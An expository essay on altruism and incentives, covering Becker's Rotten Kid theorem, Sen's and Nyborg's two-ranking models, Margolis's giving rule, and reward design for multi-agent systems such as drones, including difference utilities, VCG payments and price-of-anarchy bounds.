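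In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) sets out the conditions for the general argument. The child must care only about his own consumption, and the parent must want him to consume more when the family has more money. She must also divide the money after he acts, and be rich enough to give him something whatever he does. His consumption then depends only on the family's total income and rises with it, so he takes the action that maximizes that total. The shares don't have to be equal. If the parent's weight on the logarithm of his consumption were 0.5, he would get a third of the total, and he would still turn down the job, because a third of 115 is less than a third of 120.

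So parent and child agree about which action the child should take. A separate family function would be redundant for choosing that action, though not for ranking outcomes, because the child would still rather have all 120 for himself.

### When the selfish child misbehaves

The theorem fails if the parent gives nothing. Suppose she has 30 and the child has 60. She would like each of them to have 45, but she can't take his money, so she gives him nothing. The delivery job would leave him with 70 and her with 15, so he takes it, and the family's income falls from 90 to 85.

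Even a parent who starts out giving may not be able to discipline her child. Suppose she has an income of 100 and he has 20, and he could do something that earned him 60 and cost her 70. That would leave her with 30 and him with 80, so she would stop giving. He would still be better off than if he had behaved, because her gift would only have brought him up to 60. This is why Bergstrom requires the parent to give under every action open to the child.

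The order of events matters too. According to Dijkstra's *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (2007), Becker didn't discuss this, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer first pointed out the problem, citing *King Lear*, in which Lear gives his daughters his kingdom and then has to rely on their gratitude. If the parent gives the child 40 before he decides about the job, he takes it and ends up with 70, while she has 45. If she expects this, she gives him only 27.5, and both end up with 57.5. Both would have been better off with 60 each. The child would promise not to take the job, but he has no reason to keep the promise once he has the money.

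Waiting can make things worse, though, when the child cares about something other than money, such as leisure. Suppose the parent has 100 and the child has no income but can earn 40 by working. The child's utility is the logarithm of his consumption, minus 0.5 if he works. The parent's utility is the logarithm of her own consumption plus the child's utility, so it already includes his dislike of working.

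If he works, each consumes 70, which gives her a utility of 8.00 and him 3.75. If he stays in bed, she shares her 100 equally, which gives her 7.82 and him 3.91. So he stays in bed, and her gift rises from 30 to 50 because he has no money of his own.

This is a version of what James Buchanan in 1975 called the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people who know someone will help them have a reason to stay in need. The parent can solve it by giving 30 in advance and refusing to give more. The child's utility would then be 3.40 if he stayed in bed, so he works. But the refusal is hard to stick to, because if he stays in bed anyway, she will want to give him more.

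Dijkstra explains why the two cases call for opposite advice. The delivery job hurts the parent, so the child considers that harm only if the parent can respond afterwards. In the leisure case, once the parent has fixed her gift, the child's decision to work affects only him, so she can safely move first. If working also damaged her car, neither order would guarantee the outcome she likes best. Dijkstra applies the same analysis to a government that cares about its citizens. In cases like the lazy child's, the government gets the outcome it wants only if it can commit to a policy in advance.

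### What the theorem requires of utility

The lazy child succeeds because money is worth more to him when he has less of it. By earning nothing, he makes it cheaper for his parent to raise his utility, and so she "buys" more of it. Bergstrom's earlier *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) identifies the condition on utility functions that rules this out. If *a* stands for everyone's actions and *x*ᵢ for the money person *i* spends on consumption, each child's utility must have the form

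*u*ᵢ = *A*(*a*)*x*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ(*a*).

Here *A*(*a*) is the utility that one unit of money gives a person. Actions can change this rate, but it has to be the same for everyone and can't depend on how much money they already have. *B*ᵢ(*a*) covers everything else that person *i* likes or dislikes about the actions.

Suppose that working is as bad for the child as losing 25 units of money, however much he has. His utility is then his consumption, minus 25 if he works. Let the parent's utility be the logarithm of her consumption plus the logarithm of his utility. If he works and earns 40, the family has 140 − 25 = 115 units to divide, and each gets 57.5. If he stays in bed, each gets 50, so he works. If he minded working as much as losing 45, he would stay in bed, and his parent would agree that he should.

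Economists call this transferable utility. The child's actions can change the total the parent divides but not the rate at which she trades one person's utility for another's, so everyone wants the largest total.

Bergstrom writes that the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". A selfish child might reduce the family's income if doing so made it cheaper for the parent to help him than his sister. A child may also spend too much now instead of saving, and rely on his parents later. The theorem can also fail when a family faces an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to move to another city.

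Biologists have had a similar argument about animal families. Richard Alexander maintained that natural selection favours offspring that maximise the whole family's reproductive success. Richard Dawkins objected that, genetically, an offspring's own reproduction counts for twice as much as a sibling's. Alexander conceded the point but replied that parents are bigger and stronger and so can get their way, whereas the head of the family in Becker's model relies only on transfers of money.

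### Altruists who fail to trade

Outside the family, people who care about each other can still miss a deal that would benefit them both. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) studies a buyer and a seller who name their prices at the same time. They trade if the most the buyer will pay is at least what the seller asks.

Suppose an item is worth 7 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, but the seller asks 20 and the buyer offers 0. Each counts the other's gain at 0.6 of their own. If only the seller changed her price, she would have to give the item away to make the trade happen. She would lose 7 and the buyer would gain 10, which is worth only 6 to her. If only the buyer changed his offer, he would have to pay 20. He would lose 10 and the seller would gain 13, which is worth only 7.8 to him. So neither changes their price, and they miss a trade with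 a combined gain of 3.

This example has no private information. In Rivero-Wildemauwe's main cases, either only the buyer knows how much he values the item or only the seller knows its quality, and inefficiencies persist even when the traders are substantially altruistic.

Another motive often works better. Suppose the traders don't know in advance who will be the buyer, and each gives some weight to how she would do if the other person used the same strategy as she does. Someone who plans to ask 20 as a seller and offer 0 as a buyer will notice that two people like her would never trade. She can switch to a single price between 7 and 10 for both roles, and if the other person is still asking 20 and offering 0, she does no worse. Rivero-Wildemauwe finds that when every trade is worth making, any such weight, however small, is enough for full efficiency, even with private information. When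 some trades do more harm than good, the weight has to be larger. This trader need not care about the other person's welfare, since the payoff she imagines is her own.

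## Two rankings within one person

People often have reasons to behave well that don't depend on caring about anyone else, as the trader does when she imagines the other person copying her strategy. A man who finds voting tedious and knows his vote won't change the result may still vote because he thinks citizens should. We can give him a utility function that ranks voting above staying at home, but it won't show whether voting makes him better off.

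Some economists therefore give each person two functions, one for her own good and one for what she thinks is best for everyone. Harsanyi proposed something close to this in the 1955 paper that contains his theorem. He distinguished a person's subjective preferences, the ones she actually has, from her ethical preferences, the ones she has or would have when she considers only impersonal reasons. A landlord may prefer low property taxes and still think, when she sets her own position aside, that higher taxes would be better for her city.

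But she has to vote for or against the tax. According to the essay *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen thought Harsanyi's two orderings improved on narrow self-interest, but complained that they give no basis for choosing when they conflict.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen gives his own account in *Rational Fools* (1977). Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say it centers on three kinds of motivation: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen illustrates the last two with the torture of strangers. If knowing about it makes you sick, you feel sympathy, and you'd feel better if it stopped. If you feel no worse but think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment.

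Sympathy fits easily into a utility function like that of Becker's altruistic parent. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two versions of sympathy in Sen's article, a feeling and a motive for action, and notes that sympathy threatens orthodox theory less than commitment does. When a sympathetic parent gives her child 40, we can infer that giving it made her better off. We can't infer this about a parent who gives out of duty, because commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

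Sen also suggested that people rank whole preference rankings from a moral point of view. The parent who gave her child's utility a weight of 0.2 chose A, the child's worst option. She might think she'd be a better parent with a weight of 0.5, and better still with a weight of 1. Another parent might make all the same choices but think 0.2 is right. Their utility functions are identical, so we would have to talk to them to find the difference. Sen thought that evidence about commitment had to include introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

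A ranking of rankings can also affect what people do. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who prefers lamb but wishes she liked vegetarian food more, and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. Sen thought a person with a single ranking for all these purposes could be consistent and still "close to being a social moron".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni took a similar view in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception* (1986). He treated pleasure and moral obligation as separate sources of value, and argued that calling both "utility" makes the word meaningless, because it then fits whatever people do.

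### The consumer and the citizen

The most detailed model of two rankings comes from a problem with contingent valuation surveys, in which interviewers ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner lake. Economists add up the answers and compare the total with the cost. Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, argues that some people answer as consumers and others as citizens, and that the economists usually don't know which.

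In the model, each respondent can judge how well off anyone is, including herself. Ann's estimate of person *i*'s well-being is

*v*ᵢ = *v*(*x*ᵢ, *y*; *a*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is that person's income after tax, *y* is the amount of the public good, which everyone shares, and *a*ᵢ stands for the person's characteristics. When Ann answers as a consumer, she considers only her own well-being. When she answers as a citizen, she uses her subjective social welfare function,

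*W* = *W*(*v*₁, *v*₂, ..., *v*ₙ),

which rises with the well-being of each of the *n* members of society. Bob has a *W* of his own. He may disagree with Ann about how well off people are, or care more than she does about equality. Harsanyi held that rational impersonal preferences must rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utility, but Nyborg drops this requirement to allow for a variety of ethical views.

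In Nyborg's model, Ann's well-being does not depend on anyone else's, and *W* includes her well-being as one item among *n*. *W* therefore differs from an altruist's utility function, which describes the altruist's own interests and includes other people's good because it affects her. When Ann pays for a project because *W* ranks it higher, she may end up worse off.

This matters when we combine people's answers. An economist who wants to measure the good of society can add up everyone's well-being. Even if she includes Ann's pleasure at Bob's good fortune, she is still counting something that is good for Ann. If she adds up everyone's *W* instead, she is adding opinions about the total, and the result is what Nyborg calls a social welfare function with social welfare functions as its arguments.

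### What an answer of $30 means

Suppose Ann lives in a village of 100 people and tells an interviewer that she would pay $30 for a cleaner lake. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a dollar is worth one unit of well-being to everyone, however much money they have, and that as a citizen Ann ranks outcomes by total well-being. Her answer could mean any of three things:

1. As a consumer, she means that the lake is worth $30 to her. We learn nothing about what it's worth to anyone else.
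2. As a citizen who assumes that everyone will pay the same amount, she means that a charge of $30 each would be acceptable. She therefore thinks the lake is worth $3,000 to the village. Nyborg calls this "shared responsibility".
3. As a citizen who assumes that nobody else will pay, she means that the lake is worth $30 to the whole village, including her. That is an average of 30 cents per person. Nyborg calls this "sole responsibility".

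Interviewers often don't tell respondents what other people will pay, because a consumer doesn't need to know. A citizen does, and has to guess.

Someone who assumes she alone will pay for a project can give a very large answer when asked what she would pay. If everyone is alike and Ann cares about total well-being, her answer for a small project is *n* times what she would pay as a consumer. Nyborg gives the example of a project worth a tenth of a cent a year to each of Norway's 4.3 million inhabitants. A citizen who thought she alone would pay for it should be willing to give $4,300 a year.

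Now suppose the lake has only two users, Ann and Bob, who both want the greatest total well-being. It is worth $20 to Ann and $10 to Bob. Ann answers as a consumer and says $20. Bob answers as a citizen with sole responsibility, so he adds Ann's benefit to his own and says $30. The answers sum to $50, although the lake is worth only $30 to the two of them, because Ann's benefit is counted twice. If cleaning the lake costs $40, an economist who compares the totals will recommend the project, even though Ann and Bob would both judge it a waste of $10.

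A few people who answer as citizens can distort a large survey. If the lake is worth $30 to each of the 100 villagers, its total value is $3,000. But if 99 of them answer as consumers and one, who can afford it, answers $3,000 as if solely responsible for the lake, the survey total is 99 × $30 + $3,000 = $5,970.

The economist Paul Milgrom proposed leaving altruistic values out of the sum. This works for Ann and Bob, because Bob would then say $10. But a villager who says $30 because she thinks everyone should pay $30 wouldn't know what to subtract, since her answer concerns the benefit to others but is no larger than a consumer's answer. Nyborg concludes that interviewers would have to get respondents to take a personal point of view from the start, and doubts it would be wise to train people to think more individualistically about nature.

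Asking everyone to answer as a citizen also causes problems, because the total would then depend on people's ethical views and on their guesses about each other's well-being. Nyborg also cites the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who objected to letting policy depend on how much people will pay for their political views. He thought public discussion should decide which view has the best argument.

The citizen role may also explain some answers that have puzzled economists. Suppose a woman has an income of 100 and needs 20 to live on, and her well-being from money is ten times the natural logarithm of whatever she has above 20. A project would give 0.1 units of well-being to each of 1,000 people, including her. As a consumer, she would pay about 0.80 to get the project, or accept about 0.80 to go without it. As a citizen with sole responsibility for the decision, she weighs her money against the total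 gain of 100 units. She would pay almost 80, leaving her barely more than she needs to live on, and she would pay hardly any more for a project ten times as good. But she would need about 1.76 million to give the project up.

This woman refuses any realistic sum because she only wants the greatest total well-being, and her own consumption is a poor substitute for a benefit to a thousand people. She doesn't believe that nature has rights that money can't offset, though some economists have taken such refusals as a sign of that belief. Nyborg doesn't claim that the two roles fully explain such answers.

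### Does a person with two rankings have a preference?

If the landlord's two rankings disagree about the property tax, it's unclear what she is doing when she votes. Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, calls the idea that a person can rank all her possible actions the "single utility assumption", and says it appeals because it's hard to understand what choosing means if the chooser can't somehow rank the alternatives. If the landlord has a way to settle the conflict, we can ask what ranking results from it. If she doesn't, we seem unable to infer anything about what she prefers from her vote.

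Brennan adds that economists' notion of efficiency also needs a ranking, because we can't say that a change makes someone better off unless we can compare her situation before and after it. Nyborg accepts that having two rankings is a problem for this notion, since a change can make everyone better off by their personal rankings but not by their social ones.

Nyborg's respondents have a ranking whenever they answer a question, because each of them takes one role for the whole survey. A single ranking can fail when we combine choices from different settings. Suppose a woman is considering three uses for the empty lot next to her house. For herself, she likes a garden best, then a playground, then a clinic. For the city, she thinks the order should be reversed. At a meeting where neighbours speak for their own interests, she backs the garden over the playground and the playground over the clinic.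 In a city referendum, she votes for the clinic over the garden. Each of her rankings is consistent, but her choices form a cycle, so no single ranking of the three uses can reproduce them.

A defender of the single ranking can reply that we have described her options too coarsely. If "the clinic, in a referendum" and "the clinic, at a neighbours' meeting" are different options, the circle disappears. But this reply would work whatever she chose. *Altruism and morality* (2025) objects that utility maximisation can fit any behaviour if we choose suitable assumptions and contextual variables, so we can't learn much about a person's motives from the fit. A theory with two rankings is just as flexible unless we can tell in advance which one a person will use. In the 1996 paper, Nyborg leaves the question of which role people take mostly to psychologists and sociologists. The published version,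 *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (2000), goes further and suggests ways to test which role respondents take, according to EAERE, the association of environmental economists that gave the paper an award in 2002.

In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) agrees with much of Sen's criticism but wants economists to keep a single notion of preference and study the many things that shape it. For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything that matters to the person's choice, including duty, affection and self-interest. Rankings by the person's own comfort or by the good of the city are partial evaluations that help determine the total one. The man who votes out of duty therefore prefers to vote, even though he'd be more comfortable at home.

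This removes much of the conflict with Sen. Hausman and Sen agree that people choose things that are worse for them. Sen describes this as a gap between choice and welfare, and Hausman's notion of preference allows the same gap, since preferring something doesn't mean believing it is better for oneself. Hausman gives up the inference from preference to welfare, which the economists who add up survey answers rely on.

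The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), asked how far commitment takes people away from their own goals. Suppose Ann would rather go to the concert but goes to the cinema because Bob wants to. She may have made Bob's evening one of her own goals, which Pettit calls goal-modifying commitment, or she may be acting on Bob's goal without adopting it, which he calls goal-displacing commitment. Pettit finds the first unproblematic but the second hard to make sense of, because someone who acts intentionally seems to be pursuing some goal of her own. For example, if Ann buys two cinema tickets so that Bob can see the film, she wants him to see it.

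If Pettit is right, commitment alone doesn't show that a person's choices need two functions. One function can represent Ann's goals, but it doesn't measure how much she enjoyed the evening.

### Testing the dispute on Margolis's rule

Howard Margolis answers Brennan's question in *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1982) with a rule for settling conflicts between the two rankings. He imagines a person named Smith with two parts. S-Smith values only Smith's own welfare, and G-Smith values the group's welfare as Smith sees it. The blog Crawl Across the Ocean, in *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010), quotes the rule that divides Smith's resources between them. The more good his next dollar would do for the group relative to himself, the more he tends to give it away. But the larger the share of his resources he has already given, the more weight he puts on his selfish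 interests.

Margolis thought evolution could preserve this kind of altruism more easily than an unlimited kind, because selfish people can't exploit it as much. In later work, he called the model "neither selfish nor exploited".

Suppose Smith has an income of $100. A dollar he keeps is worth 1 to S-Smith, and a dollar he gives to a flood-relief fund is worth 3 to G-Smith. The weight on his selfish interests starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each 1% of his income he gives away. He stops giving when the next dollar's value to G-Smith equals its value to S-Smith times this weight, which happens at a weight of 3, after he has given $20. If a dollar given were worth only 2 to G-Smith, he would stop at $10.

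A single function can reproduce all of this. Let *k* be the money Smith keeps, *x* the amount he gives and *b* the value of a given dollar to the group. Then he acts as if he were maximising

*U* = *k* + *bx* − 5*x*²/(*k* + *x*).

With an income of 100 and *b* = 3, *U* is 100 if he gives nothing, 115 if he gives 10, 120 if he gives 20 and 115 if he gives 30. The formula also works for other incomes and values of *b*, and we could construct a similar one if money were worth less to richer people.

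It even covers what the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock called the paradox of "bifurcated man", who maximises profit in business and serves the public in office. As Margolis explains, a shopkeeper in a competitive market can do little good by sacrificing his profits, while a senior official's decisions can affect all of society. In the formula, *b* is low in the shop and high in the ministry, so Smith can behave quite differently in the two places without switching functions.

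But this function also depends on how much a person has already given, whereas the usual altruistic function depends only on what everyone ends up with. Suppose Smith and Jones have 100 each, and Smith gives 20 to the fund. Smith now has 80, Jones has 100 and the fund has 20. Smith has done his share, so he gives nothing more. Suppose instead that Smith starts with 80 and Jones with 120, and Jones gives the 20. The holdings are then the same as in the first case, and Smith can still give as much of his 80 as he likes. But he hasn't given anything yet, so he gives 16.

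No function of the final amounts can produce both choices, because Smith faces the same possible distributions each time. The formula for *U* can, because its last term depends on what Smith himself has given. *Crawl Across the Ocean* lists several assumptions that Margolis thought economists make without admitting it. Two of them are that a person has only one utility function, and that he cares only about who has which goods, not about his own part in bringing this about. To predict Smith's donations, we must drop the second assumption but can keep the first.

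Dividing Smith into two parts still helps explain the formula. Someone who saw only *U* would not know why it contained a penalty that grows with the share of income Smith gives. In Margolis's account, the penalty is there because Smith wants to do his part without letting others take advantage of him. A psychologist who preferred a single function could give the same reason by calling it a desire to contribute one's fair share. So the explanation needs two considerations, but it doesn't strictly need two utility functions.

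When Smith gives 20, *U* rises from 100 to 120. An economist who took *U* as a measure of his well-being would conclude that giving had made him 20 units better off. But by S-Smith's function he is 20 units worse off, and by G-Smith's the gift is worth 60 to the group. We can't recover the S-Smith and G-Smith figures from his choices alone, because other combinations of self-interest, concern for the group and fairness could produce the same *U*. His stopping at 20 also doesn't mean he thinks 20 is the best amount for the group, since G-Smith would have liked him to give more.

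The true effect on his welfare may lie between these figures. Nyborg notes that people's well-being probably depends partly on living up to their own ethical views, so giving may improve Smith's well-being, and an economist would have to find out by how much. A charity can use *U* to forecast his donations without answering that question, but a government would need the answer to know whether a tax to pay for flood relief would hurt him.

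## One goal for the system, separate goals for its parts

Margolis gave Smith two sets of aims to explain how people already behave. Engineers who build a system with many parts, such as a fleet of drones, can choose what each part, or agent, pursues. They start with one function for the whole system, usually written *G*, and then decide which function to give each agent.

The obvious choice is to give every agent *G*, but agents sometimes achieve a higher *G* when each has a function of its own. Rădulescu and colleagues, whose survey supplied the example of the two commuters, call a group of learning agents cooperative when they all have the same reward function, and list traffic control and scheduling electricity generators as examples.

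### Three ways to reward two drones

Suppose two drones can each watch one of two sites on the edge of a wildfire, one worth 10 and the other 4. *G* is the total value of the sites that at least one drone is watching, so a second drone at the same site adds nothing. The best arrangement is one drone at each site, which makes *G* 14. If both drones start at the more valuable site, *G* is 10, and whether one of them moves depends on its reward.

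| Each drone's reward | If it stays | If it alone moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 10 | 14 | One moves, *G* = 14 |
| Equal share of its site's value | 5 | 4 | Neither moves, *G* = 10 |
| Difference utility | 0 | 4 | One moves, *G* = 14 |

An agent's difference utility is the value of *G* given the agent's action, minus the value *G* would have if we replaced that action with a fixed default. The default here is that the drone is absent. When both drones are at the first site, removing one leaves *G* at 10, so each drone's difference utility is 10 − 10 = 0. If one moves, its difference utility is 14 − 10 = 4.

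Equal sharing looks natural because the rewards always add up to *G*. But it gives a drone 5 for being at a site that the other drone would cover anyway. The difference utility avoids this because a lone change of action alters it by exactly as much as it alters *G*. Write *a* for agent *i*'s action, *a*′ for another action it could take, *c* for its default and *o* for everyone else's actions. Then

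*D*ᵢ(*a*, *o*) = *G*(*a*, *o*) − *G*(*c*, *o*), so

*D*ᵢ(*a*′, *o*) − *D*ᵢ(*a*, *o*) = *G*(*a*′, *o*) − *G*(*a*, *o*).

The term *G*(*c*, *o*) cancels because it doesn't depend on what agent *i* does. (In game theory, this makes *G* an exact potential for the agents' difference utilities.) The proof works for any subtracted term that depends only on the other agents. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* mentions using some other fixed action, or averaging over all the actions the agent might have taken, instead of treating the agent as absent. If the default is "at the second site", each drone's difference utility is −4 while both are at the first site and 0 if it moves, so it still gains 4 by moving.

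The difference utility doesn't rank every outcome as *G* does. A drone alone at the first site has a difference utility of 10 whether the other drone is at the second site or on the ground, while *G* is 14 in the first case and 10 in the second. Neither function can therefore replace the other for ranking outcomes. But once we fix what the other drone does, both functions rank this drone's options in the same order, so either one is enough to guide its choice.

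That agreement can fail if an agent can influence the others. Suppose both drones are at the first site and one can jam the other's radio, forcing it to land. Jamming would raise the first drone's difference utility from 0 to 10, although *G* would stay at 10. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) handles such cases by replacing everything the agent's choice affects, not just the agent's own action, with a default in the subtracted term. Both drones would then be absent from that term, so the first drone would score 10 whether or not it jammed the other.

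### Why giving everyone *G* can fail

Giving both drones *G* worked as well as giving them the difference utility. Now suppose a hundred drones are trying different sites and learning from their rewards. One drone might make a bad move while several others make good ones, and *G* might still rise by 30. That drone would then learn that its bad move was a good one. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is called the credit assignment problem.

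Wolpert and colleagues define the "learnability" of a reward as how strongly it responds to the agent's own behaviour (the signal), divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's (the noise). An agent's own behaviour has the same effect on *G* and on its difference utility. But subtracting the default term removes much of the other agents' effect, so the difference utility usually has less noise.

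They tested this on a version of a problem by the economist Brian Arthur. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with *x* agents is worth *x* times *e* to the power of −*x*/6, which is highest, at about 2.21, when six agents come. *G* is the sum of the seven nights' values. There are far too many agents for every night to have six, so *G* is highest when six go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh.

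Under equal sharing, each visitor gets *e* to the power of −*x*/6, which is higher on emptier nights. So agents leave the busier nights until each night has about 24 visitors and is worth only 0.44. Under the difference utility, a seventh visitor to a night with six would lower that night's value by about 0.03 and get a negative reward. One more person in a crowd of 132 makes almost no difference to that night's value, so agents in the crowd stay there rather than move to a night with six.

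In a typical run, after 2,000 weeks, the average weekly value was 13.05 with the difference utility, 6.01 when every agent received *G* and 3.25 with equal sharing. The agents who received *G* eventually found the best arrangement, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those who received the difference utility. In an easier version where only one night had any value, the agents who received *G* took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. *G* worked well when there were few agents.

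The difference utility also took less information to calculate. An agent needed only the attendance on the night it went, while *G* required the attendance on all seven nights.

The experiment shows that a shared reward can be slow to learn from, but not that every system with a shared reward will have this problem. It simulated very simple learners, each of which kept only a running estimate of its reward for each night. A designer can also reduce the noise by changing how the agents learn. Rădulescu and colleagues describe methods in which agents share extra information during training and then act separately.

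No reward removes the noise completely. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, we can't in general give every agent a reward that depends only on its own behaviour and also rises whenever its behaviour raises *G*. For example, a drone that goes to the first site adds 10 to *G* if the other drone is elsewhere and nothing if the other drone is already there, so any reward that tracks *G* has to depend on where the other drone is.

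### Paying people the value of the whole

Engineers can write a drone's reward function, but people arrive with utility functions of their own, and a planner may not know what those functions are. The economist Theodore Groves found payments that solve both problems. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must all go to the concert or all go to the cinema, and that these are their values in dollars:

| | Concert | Cinema |
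|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 20 |
| Carol | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

The planner asks each of them for these numbers and picks the option with the larger total. If everyone is honest, they go to the cinema. But if Ann claims that the concert is worth 40 to her, they go to the concert.

With Groves payments, each person receives the sum of the values that the *others* reported for the chosen option. If everyone is honest, Ann receives 35, Bob 15 and Carol 20. Adding what the cinema is worth to each of them brings everyone to 35, the group's total. If Ann exaggerates, she gets a concert worth 30 and a payment of 0, which leaves her 5 worse off than if she had been honest.

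The same argument works for any set of options. Ann's total payoff is her own true value plus the others' reported values. The planner maximises her *reported* value plus the others' reported values. So if she tells the truth, the planner maximises her payoff, even if the others lie. Ann now ranks the two outings as the group does, without caring about Bob or Carol.

This is expensive because the planner pays out 70 for an outing worth 35. In a group of *n* people, each person's payment is the total value minus their own value, so the payments add up to *n* − 1 times the total value.

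To recover the money, the planner can charge each person a fee that depends only on what the others reported. Since nobody can change their own fee, honesty is still best. In the usual version, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the fee is the highest total the others could have had without that person. Ann's fee is 35, because Bob and Carol would have gone to the cinema without her. Bob's and Carol's fees are 30 each, because the concert would have won if either were absent. So Ann pays nothing overall, Bob pays 15 and Carol pays 10. Their total payoffs of 0, 5 and 5 are their difference utilities, each equal to the group's total of 35 minus the best total without that person.

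The planner now has 25 left over and can't simply split it equally among the three. Ann would get 8.33 if she reported truthfully, but she could raise her share to 11 by claiming that the concert was worth 34 to her. They would still go to the cinema, but Bob would pay 19 and Carol 14. To keep everyone honest, the planner has to send the money elsewhere, or at least make sure that each person's refund doesn't depend on their own report.

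The payments also rely on a dollar being worth the same to everyone, however much money they have. If a dollar is worth much more to Bob than to Ann, the option with the highest dollar total may not be the best one for the group. Bergstrom needed a similar condition on money for the Rotten Kid theorem.

### How badly a group can end up

Even when every agent has a good reason to raise *G*, the group can settle at an equilibrium where *G* is lower than it could be. An equilibrium is a set of actions from which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, define the price of anarchy as the value of *G* at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value of *G*. A price of anarchy of 1 means every equilibrium achieves the best possible *G*.

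With equal sharing, the drones' only equilibrium has both of them at the first site, so the price of anarchy is 10/14, or about 0.71. If the second site were worth just under 5 instead of 4, the ratio would be close to 2/3. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove a formula which implies that two agents under equal sharing can't do worse than 2/3. With up to *k* agents at a site, the worst case is *k*/(2*k* − 1), which approaches 1/2 as *k* grows.

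The difference utility gave a better result for these two drones, but its guarantee is lower. Suppose instead that both sites are worth 10. The first drone can reach either site, and the second can either go to the first site or stay on the ground. If the first drone is at the first site and the second is on the ground, *G* is 10. The first drone's difference utility is 10 at either site, and the second drone's is 0 whether it takes off or not. Neither can gain by changing, although *G* could be 20. Giving both drones *G* leaves them stuck in the same way.

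Equal sharing would get the drones out of this situation. The second drone would fly to the first site for a share of 5, and the first drone would then leave for the second site, where it would get 10.

But equal sharing can rule out the best arrangement, as it did when the sites were worth 10 and 4. The difference utility never does, because at the best arrangement no agent can raise *G* by changing only its own choice, so no agent can raise its difference utility that way either.

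The drones that are stuck at half the best value are the worst case for a large class of problems. Adrian Vetta proved that the value of *G* at any equilibrium is at least half the best possible value, under conditions that Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, set out:

- *G* depends only on what the agents cover between them. It is never negative, and covering more never lowers it.
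- Returns diminish, so covering something adds no more to *G* when the agents already cover more.
- Each agent's payoff is at least its marginal contribution, which is *G* minus what *G* would be without that agent.
- The payoffs add up to no more than *G*.

A marginal-contribution payoff is a difference utility whose default is the agent's absence. Such payoffs meet the last two conditions whenever the first two hold. The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement.

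1. At the equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching to its part in the best arrangement. So its payoff is at least what it would get by switching, which is at least what it would contribute there.
2. Because returns diminish, those contributions add up to at least the gain in *G* from adding the whole best arrangement to what the agents already cover.
3. That gain is at least *G*(best) − *G*(equilibrium), because covering more never lowers *G*.
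4. The payoffs at the equilibrium add up to no more than *G*(equilibrium). So *G*(equilibrium) is at least *G*(best) − *G*(equilibrium), and therefore at least half of *G*(best).

Chen and colleagues let each agent maximise a mixture of its own payoff and the group's total, and find that the guarantee in these problems stays at one half however altruistic the agents are.

In some other problems, altruism makes the worst case worse. Suppose two farmers can each use an old pump that costs 4 a year or a new one that costs 1, and each pump's users split its cost equally. If both use the old pump, each pays 2. A selfish farmer would switch to the new one and pay 1. But a farmer who gives equal weight to her own cost and the total cost has no reason to switch, because she would save 1 but raise the total from 4 to 5. Both may stay with the old pump and pay four times what they need to. Chen and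 colleagues also prove an upper limit on how costly the *best* equilibrium can be, and this limit falls as altruism rises.

### Designing for the worst case

Designers can guarantee more than half of the best value by choosing the agents' rewards for that purpose. For problems like the drones', Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a rule by Martin Gairing that guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best value. When up to ten agents can choose the same site, a lone agent gets the site's full value, two agents get about 42% each and three get about 25% each. The rewards at a shared site don't need to add up to its full value when the agents are machines.

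Raising the guarantee can make the best equilibrium worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if agents know only which sites they can reach, what those sites are worth and how many agents are at them, then any rule that raises the guarantee to 63% also allows problems where even the *best* equilibrium reaches only about 63%. They avoid this trade-off by also telling each agent the value of the best uncovered site that other agents connected to it could reach. An agent uses its marginal contribution when it can reach an uncovered site at least that valuable, and Gairing's rule when it can't. The 63% guarantee still holds, and the best arrangement is always an equilibrium.

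Problems where a second agent at a site adds some value, but less than the first, need a different rule. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) gives one that guarantees at least 1 − *c*/*e* of the best possible value, where *c* is 0 if every agent adds as much as the first and 1 if the last one adds nothing.

All these guarantees assume that agents can see how many others have chosen the same site. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) studies agents who can see only some of the others. A "blind" agent can't see anyone else, so it values every site as if it were alone there. If five blind drones choose among five sites worth 10 each, all five may choose the same site, and *G* will be 10 instead of 50.

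More generally, with *n* agents of whom *κ* are blind, marginal-contribution rewards guarantee either 1/(1 + *κ*) or 1/*n* of the best value, whichever is larger. One blind agent leaves the guarantee at one half, and two lower it to a third in any group of three or more. Singh and colleagues calculated the best possible rule for 15 agents and found that with even one blind agent, no rule guaranteed more than marginal contribution, so Gairing's rule lost its advantage.

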